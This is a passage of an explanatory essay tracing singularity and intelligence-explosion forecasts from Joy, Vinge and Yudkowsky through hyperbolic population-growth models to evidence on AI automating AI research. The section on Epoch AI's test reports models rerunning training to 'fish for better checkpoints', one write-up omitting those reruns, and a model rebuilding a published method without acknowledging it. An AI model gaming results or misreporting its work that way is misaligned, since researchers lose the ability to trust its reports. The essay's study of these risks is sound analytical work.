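Gubrud was mainly concerned with armed states. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy worried more about individuals. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves, and that one person might misuse these technologies without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. The danger then grows with the number of people able to do so. If each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of launching an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 1% with ten thousand such people and 63% with a million.

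Joy wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous research. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Hour* (2003), added laboratory accidents to the list of dangers and gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until the end of the century. The novelist David Brin objected in his essay *Singularities and Nightmares* that publicly giving up research would push it into secret laboratories. He thought a society in which people freely criticise one another's work has a better chance of catching dangerous mistakes.

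### Vinge's futures without a Singularity

Vinge had earlier suggested that his fellow novelists could use a war to keep their imagined futures intelligible. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) asked what the next several thousand years might hold if superhuman minds never came. He still called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and Vinge (2010) repeated this along with his earlier prediction that it would arrive between 2005 and 2030. This ranks the Singularity above the other futures in which civilisation survives, but it doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe.

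Vinge's 2007 talk describes a scenario in which the Singularity never happens because nobody solves the software problem he had raised in 1998. Large projects go so badly wrong that the only option is to abandon them. Demand for faster hardware falls because no program can exploit it, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law ends before hardware reaches a physical limit. Research on materials then stagnates, partly for lack of better computers. Nobody ever develops AI or Drexler's assemblers. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

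In 1993 he had expected people to see such a slowdown as a golden age. By 2007 he thought it might make humanity less likely to survive to 2100, because the threats from war and environmental damage would remain. He thought people had already half forgotten the years from 1970 to 1990, when countries might have used tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within days.

Vinge described three ways history might continue. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes countries back into mutually assured destruction, in which each side deters an attack by threatening to destroy the other in return. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his talk, the war takes one "bad afternoon", and the survivors return to the Stone Age and gradually die out. Vinge was sceptical of some claims about nuclear winter. He was more troubled that military planners keep raising the level of damage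 they consider acceptable, and that very clever people work on making greater destruction possible.

"The Golden Age" is the optimistic scenario. The population falls peacefully to about three billion, everyone has a high standard of living, and education and the Internet help ordinary people act more wisely than their leaders. Vinge also wanted research into longer, healthier lives, because people who may still be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to plan that far ahead.

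In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly falls, or at least staggers, and recovers. Vinge thought this the most probable of the three scenarios. In "The Golden Age", civilisation has to avoid every major disaster for thousands of years, on an unstable planet and with technology that can cause terrible destruction. He thought that even the best planning would fail sooner or later. He gave less reason to expect recovery, and he admitted that almost nothing is known about how deep such collapses would be or how long they would last. The worst could probably kill everyone, in which case "The Wheel of Time" would end much as "A Return to MADness" does.

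In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Vinge's three scenarios roughly match the first three, and the Singularity matches the last. The Golden Age scenario is not quite a plateau, though, because Vinge expected the species to become something greater eventually, even if it took 20,000 or 50,000 years.

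Vinge thought so much was uncertain because humanity has only one history to learn from. Medical researchers can learn how risky a diet is by following thousands of people, but not by following just one. Self-sufficient settlements beyond the Earth, and one day around other stars, would give humanity many separate histories, and the settlements could use radio to share what they learned. Some of them might also survive a disaster on Earth. Yudkowsky had wanted his stations as a refuge from one particular war, but Vinge wanted settlements even if nobody could predict the next disaster.

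The main obstacle was the cost of reaching orbit, which was then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram. Vinge opposed any major human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to cut that cost at least tenfold. He conceded that cheap access to space would be dangerous in the short term, because it comes close to being a weapon of mass destruction.

### How the forecasts turned out

Nobody has built weapons based on molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance that the technology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, but it did not. Even its supporters moved their dates back. *Singularity, part 4*, an essay published by the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, gives dates of 2030 or even 2040 for early nanomachines, because nobody was going to fund a major effort.

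Garfinkel considers the forecast a clear failure. As he understands it, the fear behind the forecast was a large part of the case for founding the Singularity Institute. He also says that he deliberately chose examples of poor predictions and that Yudkowsky was very young when he made this one. In 2000, the institute guessed that its AI would become superhuman in about 2008 or 2010, which was also wrong.

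Humanity's survival is weak evidence against the forecast, because nobody would be here to judge it if everyone had died. The absence of nanotechnological weapons is much stronger evidence, because if Yudkowsky had been right about the technology and humanity had survived by luck, those weapons would now exist.

Yudkowsky's date for AI was also too early, but much closer. No AI had started an intelligence explosion by 2020, but by September 2026 Chan and colleagues thought that AI research was probably approaching the threshold. The assemblers Drexler described still do not exist. An intelligence explosion may even come before nanotechnology, since Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists nanotechnology among the dangers that such an explosion could bring. CRNS dates don't account for this possibility, because each one assumes that none of the other technologies has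 arrived to speed up development.

### Replacing nanotechnology with another danger

The argument might still hold for a different weapon, but only if that weapon would probably arrive before superintelligence, would probably destroy civilisation soon after it appeared, and would leave no time for ordinary defences or agreements. People would also have to be able to speed up the development of superintelligence without making it much more dangerous.

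Nuclear weapons did arrive first, but civilisation has lived with them since 1945. They pose a continuing risk rather than certain destruction by a known date, so there is less to gain by hurrying to build the AI. If weapons were certain to kill everyone on a known date, finishing the AI a year before then could save everyone. With a steady risk of 0.2% a year, finishing ten years early avoids only about a 2% chance of failure. Hurrying would do more harm than good if it added more than that to the risk from the AI itself.

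Engineered plagues are closer to what Joy and Rees feared. The ability to make them spreads gradually, so there is no single deadline here either. People can also develop vaccines, watch for outbreaks and control access to dangerous materials without a superintelligence. If those defences fell far behind the ability to make plagues, the yearly risk could become high enough to make Yudkowsky's argument much stronger.

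In 2002, Bostrom made a version of the argument that does not depend on any particular date. The satirical EA Forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes it. Bostrom reasoned that humanity will eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence anyway. An early superintelligence would help to control nanotechnology, but early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, so it is better for superintelligence to come first. The same reasoning applies to any danger that a superintelligence could reduce. But it does not show that people should hurry if they are still learning how to build a superintelligence safely, because waiting would then lower the transition risk even as background risk accumulates.

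The satirical post takes the argument to an absurd conclusion. If 10^52 future lives are at stake, a 10^−40 chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives. At $3,000 a life, that would justify spending $3 quadrillion on friendly AI. The multiplication is correct, but the probability is made up. Yudkowsky's numbers were also guesses, but he attached dates to them, so others could find out they were wrong.

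Gubrud had named another possible replacement in his paper on nanotechnology. He thought arms factories run entirely by advanced AI would destabilise the world in the same way as self-copying factories. Hurrying to build advanced AI would not avoid that danger, because the same work would bring the factories closer.

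## How close humanity came to a runaway before AI

Long before anyone proposed a self-improving machine, the human population was growing through a similar feedback loop. More people have more ideas, some of those ideas produce more food, and the food supports more people. This loop adds minds without making any of them more capable, so it could never be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. But it has a long historical record, which a machine runaway does not yet have.

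### Why some growth reaches infinity

Suppose a population of one billion grows by 1% a year. If the rate never changes, the growth is exponential. The population doubles about every 70 years, and after 700 years it is roughly a thousand times larger, but it is finite at every date.

Now suppose that the growth rate rises with the population, so that two billion people grow by 2% a year and four billion by 4%. If N is the population and t the time in years, then

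dN/dt = N²/C,

where C is a constant (100 billion in this example). The easiest way to see what happens, as Yakovenko (2025) shows in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, is to follow 1/N instead of N. Under this rule 1/N falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date, and N is then infinite. The population follows a hyperbola,

N = C/(t₀ − t),

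where t₀ is that date. In the example it comes after 100 years. The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25 and the one after that 12½, which is the pattern of Yudkowsky's ever faster chips. With exponential growth, 1/N halves every 70 years and never gets to zero.

Population growth can run away even if the growth rate rises more slowly than the population. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette model the growth rate as proportional to some power δ of the population, and any δ above zero leads to a singularity at a finite date. If δ is 0.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a century, the model reaches the singularity after about 1,500 years.

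### The doomsday equation

In most species, a larger population grows more slowly. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food until their numbers level off. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that people are different because they can communicate. They form coalitions, and in the extreme case all of humanity acts like one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may be better at keeping its members alive.

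To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is now the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost the simple hyperbola. The estimates typically lie within about 7% of it. The curve reaches infinity in mid-November 2026, give or take 5.5 years, and the paper's full title gives the date as Friday 13 November. That was von Foerster's birthday, and the population biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026).

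The table compares the formula with rounded population counts. The last column gives the time in which the formula's population would next double.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2.71 | 2.9 | 35 years |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4.0 | 27 years |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | 14 years |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3½ years |

World population stayed above the doomsday formula's prediction for more than thirty years. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the growing divergence from the formula to the late 1970s. Both can be right, because the growth rate fell below the formula's prediction long before the population did. *Modeling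 the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Under the formula, growth would have passed 2.1% in about 1980 and kept rising. By then the population was far enough above the predicted level to stay there until the mid-1990s.

### What people said when the date came

About 8.3 billion people were alive as the date approached, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). *Science*, which had published the original paper, ran a commentary by the economist Javier Birchenall, who called the forecast's failure "a cautionary tale" about extrapolating from exceptional circumstances (Slashdot, *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month*, 2026). Demographers were harsher at the time. In 1962 Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a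 record for how quickly it proved unreliable, but he was wrong, as it did well for another three decades.

Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha had discussed the original paper with von Foerster, who wanted people to limit population growth before the planet's finite resources did. The paper supports this reading, since it proposes a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the average family at a little over two children, and calculates that the birth rate would have to fall by about half.

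That is almost exactly what happened. According to Hart (2026), in *News just in*, births fell from 32 a year per thousand people in 1960 to 16 now, and the number of children per woman fell from about five to 2.2. Cohen complains that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the paper ends by recommending that people have fewer children.

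### Do more people really produce more ideas?

Fitting a curve to past growth does not show what caused it. The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model in which ideas are the cause. One farmer can copy another's plough design without using it up, so a single invention can help everybody, and a larger population contains more potential inventors. Kremer combined this with Malthus's assumption that population grows to the limit that technology can support. The model predicts that the growth rate of population will be proportional to its size, and estimates going back a million years support this for most of history.

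Kremer's more persuasive test compares societies that had no contact with one another, which gives several separate histories instead of a single world total. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with more people should have advanced faster. They had by 1500, when the Old World was well ahead of the Americas, followed by Australia and then Tasmania. But there are very few such regions, and the larger ones also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking.

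### The singularity that birth rates "cancelled"

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that falling birth rates "cancelled" a singularity around 1960. Until then, the population had grown soon after the world got richer, which meant more potential inventors. Then families began to have fewer children than they could afford, and the extra output went into higher incomes and into machines that could replace farmhands but not inventors. World economic growth stopped accelerating at about the same time, as one would expect if ideas depend on people.

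The 1960 date applies only to the world as a whole. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) points out that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. So in the countries that produced most of the new technology, income growth stopped accelerating long before world population growth did.

A singularity could not have happened with human researchers, though Alexander's word "cancelled" also suggests that one was on its way. Critics of the 1960 paper objected that a population can't double in less time than a pregnancy lasts. The formula's doubling time drops below nine months in about May 2025. A realistic limit would apply much sooner, because only women bear children and a baby needs twenty years or so to become a researcher. Suppose world population can never grow faster than 4% a year. The formula passes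 that rate in 2002. Even if parents had gone on having as many children as they could feed, the population would then have grown exponentially, doubling every 18 years.

The population loop never came close to producing infinite growth. At its fastest, in 1968, the population was growing quickly enough to double every 33 years, about half the rate of that illustrative ceiling. Falling birth rates prevented some further acceleration, but biological limits would have stopped the acceleration soon afterwards.

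The curve is also unreliable near its end for a mathematical reason. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from a more general growth equation, as an approximation that holds only while the feedback is weak, and the feedback is strong close to the singular date.

### Roodman's model of world output

Economic output may be a better guide than population to how much a society can invent. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), world output followed a steeper curve than population from 1 to 1973 CE. Each time the years left to the singular date halved, output roughly quadrupled, while population doubled.

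Roodman modelled output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and added random shocks to represent events like the Black Death. He hoped this would make infinite output possible rather than certain. In one set of 20 simulated histories, output explodes by 3000 BCE in one and has still not exploded by 5000 CE in others. But among all paths starting in 10,000 BCE, the chance that output never explodes is only one in 100 million, and the median explosion date is 1527. For paths starting from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

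That range depends on the model being right, and Roodman's own test gives reason to doubt it. He fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and used it to simulate output in 1820. Actual output came in at the 95th percentile of the simulations. When he repeated this for later dates, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while all four results since 1990 were at low percentiles. If the model were correct, its errors would be scattered at random. Instead, it underestimated the industrial revolution and then overestimated what followed, which is a serious fault in a model that people might use to predict the next few decades.

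Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite either, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he reports that output stays finite once the model includes natural resources, and that an explosion can then turn into an implosion. The doomsday forecast had left out failures of this kind. Von Foerster assumed that humanity would avoid large-scale disasters such as nuclear war, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960).

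### How much the ancient figures can show

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BCE, so Kremer's series combines estimates from several compilers. Two of them, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, defended their work by writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Output figures add little independent evidence for early periods. Roodman's series begins with four million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard figure for bare subsistence, so its starting value is another population estimate.

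Uncertain data can fit many curves. Yakovenko describes how Johansen and Sornette tried singular dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population figures up to 2000. Each date gave a tolerable fit, with exponents between 0.88 and 1.14. More than forty years after growth had peaked, *Hominid evolution* (2010), which used a later singular date than von Foerster's, still found no clear departure from a hyperbola that began in the Stone Age.

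Growth may have followed several curves rather than one. In 2000 Hanson described economic history as a sequence of exponential phases, with foraging, farming and industry each having its own steady growth rate. Yakovenko finds that population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, then somewhat faster, and followed a steep hyperbola only from 1700 to 2000. If the pattern before 1700 had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today and the singular date would be 3130.

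Whether past growth followed a single hyperbola or a series of separate phases affects what one should expect next. If it followed a hyperbola, acceleration is normal and the slowdown since the 1960s needs explaining. If it came in phases, steady growth is normal and acceleration comes from rare inventions such as farming, whose timing cannot be predicted by extrapolating a curve. Ancient data are too poor to settle the question. The evidence for a hyperbola is much stronger in the industrial era, which also has better data, but three centuries is a short period from which to infer a law of history.

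### Turning money into researchers

Alexander thought that AI could restore the loop. Money no longer produces many more people, but it could buy computers to run AI researchers. Their discoveries would make the economy richer, and the economy could then pay for more of them. This would work even if the AIs were not much more intelligent than people, because a company could make another one without waiting twenty years for a person to grow up.

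Growth in rich countries has been steady for more than a century and shows no sign of exploding, but the theory that accounts for this also accounts for the acceleration before birth rates fell. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that, in the most plausible models, ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs an ever larger number of researchers. These models allow growth to speed up if extra output increases the population, but predict no acceleration if it no longer does. Davidson uses the same theory to assess the chance of "explosive growth" by 2100, meaning that world output grows by more than 30% a year and doubles in under three years.

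AI would remove the limit that birth rates place on growth, but factories and experiments would still take time. The historical record covers whole economies over centuries. It suggests that new ideas once led to enough further ideas to speed up growth, but it can't show whether r is above 1 for AI research, the condition for a machine runaway.

### Are humans barely intelligent enough?

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, and Yudkowsky has argued much the same. Natural selection changes brains slowly, while culture can transform a society in centuries. The first species intelligent enough to start such a civilisation should therefore do so before selection can make it much more intelligent.

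The timing does not fully fit the idea that humans have only about the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, but settled farming, writing and cities all belong to the last 10,000. If the earliest of these people were already intelligent enough to develop them, it took some 190,000 years for their descendants to start. Over those more than 7,000 generations, selection could have raised human intelligence well above the minimum. Some researchers think the modern brain is only 40,000 years old, but this view is controversial and still leaves 30,000 years of very slow progress.

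The population loop explains the delay without any shortage of intelligence, though a defender of the argument could take the delay as a sign that humans were barely capable. Four million people living for 10,000 years add up to 40 billion years of human life, which today's population lives through in about five years. If inventions depend on the number of people available to make them, Stone Age progress would have been extremely slow even among geniuses. The lack of a stable climate or suitable crops could also have held back a species that was already much more intelligent than it needed to be.

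Nothing in human evolution suggests that people are near the upper limit of intelligence, so there is no obvious reason why AI would stop improving once it matches human researchers. This supports Good's claim that better minds are possible, but it does not answer Hanson's objection about how hard each improvement would be.

The argument is also little help in estimating how far away the threshold is. Starting a civilisation and building a self-sustaining AI require different abilities, and a species barely capable of the first might be decades or millennia from the second. If anything, the argument is a reason to worry that civilisation will fail first. A species that finds AI research barely manageable could spend a long time able to destroy its civilisation but unable to build a superintelligence, as humanity has since 1945.

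## How close AI is to automating its own research

AI systems now do some of the work of AI research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose ideas and test them. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

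AI research reaches the threshold only when AI does all of the work, or enough that the remaining human part doesn't limit how fast the research goes, and when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. A laboratory could meet the first condition without the second, just as a system can pass Bostrom's crossover and still slow down.

Even a small amount of remaining human work can limit how much AI speeds up research. If choosing what to investigate takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI makes everything else instant, research goes only ten times as fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one. Writing code, running experiments and deciding what to investigate are enough to show the broad pattern. The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen,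 2024) expected AI to take over engineering more easily than generating ideas, and so far it has.

### Writing the code

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long software tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives the longest such length as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. That is more than ten doublings in about four years. Half is a low success rate, though, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a length of only 1.5 hours for 80% success, as of its survey that spring. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities had also become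 harder to measure.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its code output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, writing on METR's website (2026), calculates that this would raise total research output by a factor of only 2.83, the square root of 8. He assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and he uses a standard economic model in which code can partly replace other work.

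Suppose instead that every piece of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. If coding took half of researchers' time and then took no time at all, they would produce twice as much research and use twice as much code. They would have no reason to write eight times as much. Kwa therefore concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree. The argument assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs or people use it to try out weaker ideas.

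Researchers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) has since found signs that newer models speed programmers up, but its trials have become unreliable because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. In a METR (2026) survey, people typically said that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of what they produced by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

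### Finding something new

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a problem that human researchers had already solved. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on this method. Each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors, no internet access, and instructions to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The models had to think of the ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and try again.

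On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar running times and excluded improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from methods the model already knew. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Their transcripts acknowledge that this would inflate the result, and Fable 5's describes the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted the repeats. A laboratory that has to check every result by hand saves much less labour than the quantity of AI work suggests.

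Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short too, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper to read. The models therefore struggled both to think of a good idea and to make one work.

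The comparison is harsh because people publish the methods that succeed. Many capable researchers with the same 3,000 hours would also have found nothing as good. The comparison also covers only one problem, so it can't show how often a model would succeed on others.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, explains that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. Two papers is a very small sample, and authors may be harsh graders of work on their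 own question, but the result is consistent with Epoch AI's.

### One laboratory at twice its old speed

These tests measure what a model can do alone. Inside a laboratory, models work with people who can supply the judgement they lack, so AI could speed up research considerably while still failing both tests.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain this. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance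 accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The central figure comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

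Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models, taken alone, could be read as showing a single jump with the model called Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much less plausible. The distinction matters for the threshold because a single jump only moves a laboratory from one steady speed to another, whereas in a runaway the speed keeps rising.

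Anthropic's early-warning threshold is roughly the point at which progress, plausibly because of AI, is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

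Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also works out how much help each researcher must be getting. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms normally supply half to two thirds of it and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

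Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. The agreement between these figures is limited evidence that they are right, because programmers have misjudged their own speed before and nobody has measured whether labour and experiments matter equally.

### The returns parameter

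In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI rapidly accelerates its own progress by improving algorithms, without needing more chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that fully automating AI research and development could start one. Their case depends on software efficiency doubling more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles (r > 1).

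Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so r is also the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research. If R is the total research done so far, the AI workforce is proportional to R^r. The workforce is also what adds to R, so

dR/dt = cR^r,

where c is a constant. The growth rate of R is then proportional to R^(r − 1). This is the equation for runaway population growth that Johansen and Sornette used, with r − 1 in place of δ. If r is above 1, R therefore reaches infinity at a finite date on paper.

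Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. If efficiency doubles every 12 months while total research doubles every 17, r is about 1.4. Epoch AI estimated r at roughly 1.4 for image recognition but only about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson started from the image recognition figure, raised it because better software also makes each AI researcher more capable, and lowered it because the supply of chips would no longer be growing. He settled on a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

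The table supposes that the first doubling of research after full automation takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.52 times | The tenth doubling takes 21 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | The tenth doubling takes 21 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | The series ends after almost four years |
| 1.4 | 0.76 times | The series ends after about two years |
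| 3.6 | 0.16 times | The series ends after about seven months |

Davidson's range therefore includes both a fizzle and an explosion that ends within a year. Using a similar starting distribution, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 that full automation had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one. Software cannot improve for ever, so r must eventually fall below 1. The past data also come from human researchers, and nobody knows whether AI researchers working on much more advanced systems would get the same returns.

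### Chips for experiments

AI researchers have to train models with a training method to learn much about it. This takes chips, and in a software-only explosion the number of chips is fixed. The image-recognition estimate comes from years when the numbers of researchers and chips were both growing. If they grew at the same rate and mattered equally, labour alone would account for half of the 1.4, or 0.7, and there would be no explosion.

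A shortage of chips may limit AI research however much labour there is. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can make up for the shortage, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips sets a ceiling on the pace of research. If labour and chips start out equally important and the elasticity is 0.5, an infinite supply of AI researchers would only double the pace. At 0.8, the ceiling is sixteen times the original pace.

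*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labour and chips, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the first model the elasticity is about 2.6, so labour readily replaces chips. The second model accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, which makes each full-sized experiment more expensive. The elasticity is then about zero, so extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. Which estimate is better depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model, and data on four companies are not enough to settle that.

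Davidson disputes the second model because algorithms have kept improving even though laboratories cannot run many more full-sized experiments than before. Laboratories have bought far more chips, but their largest models have grown about as fast. If full-sized experiments were the main limit, we would expect progress to have slowed already. Davidson adds that better algorithms make every experiment need less compute, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them each year.

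According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This is evidence that the present pace is not close to a ceiling. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and results from a laboratory whose chip supply is growing can't tell us what would happen if that growth stopped.

### Toby Ord's doubts

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord said he thought recursive self-improvement probably would not cause an intelligence explosion, though he found one credible. He thought the outcome depended largely on what kind of work remains. If progress requires only many small adjustments to present systems, each of which visibly helps, AI may be able to make them and growth could be explosive. Progress may instead require rare creative ideas, such as the original idea of building intelligence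 out of networks of simple units. Ord thought AI had not yet shown that it could produce such ideas. The models' failures in the Epoch AI and Kirgis tests support this view, but the acceleration at Anthropic suggests that a laboratory can make a lot of progress through small adjustments.

Ord also compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who would still need years of experience to run a large company. He puts the delay at six months to twenty years, depending on the job. This is a good reason to expect the wider economy to change slowly. It is a weaker reason to doubt an explosion in AI research, because a system developed in an AI laboratory would already have plenty of experience of the relevant work.

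His median date for transformative AI is 2038. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that have at least doubled the pace of science and technology. He said he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. The interview took place four months before METR published its assessment.

### Comparing the forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply in response to that assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could hire the best humans in the world. They also give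 a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Several simple extrapolations put the arrival of the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, though many use figures from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they appear. The project's main model gives February 2027, but only after Lifland and colleagues keep just the simulated histories that match METR's estimate. In August, the most aggressive version of that model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The February date therefore comes from the extreme tail of a model that had just failed badly, and the simpler extrapolations are a better guide.

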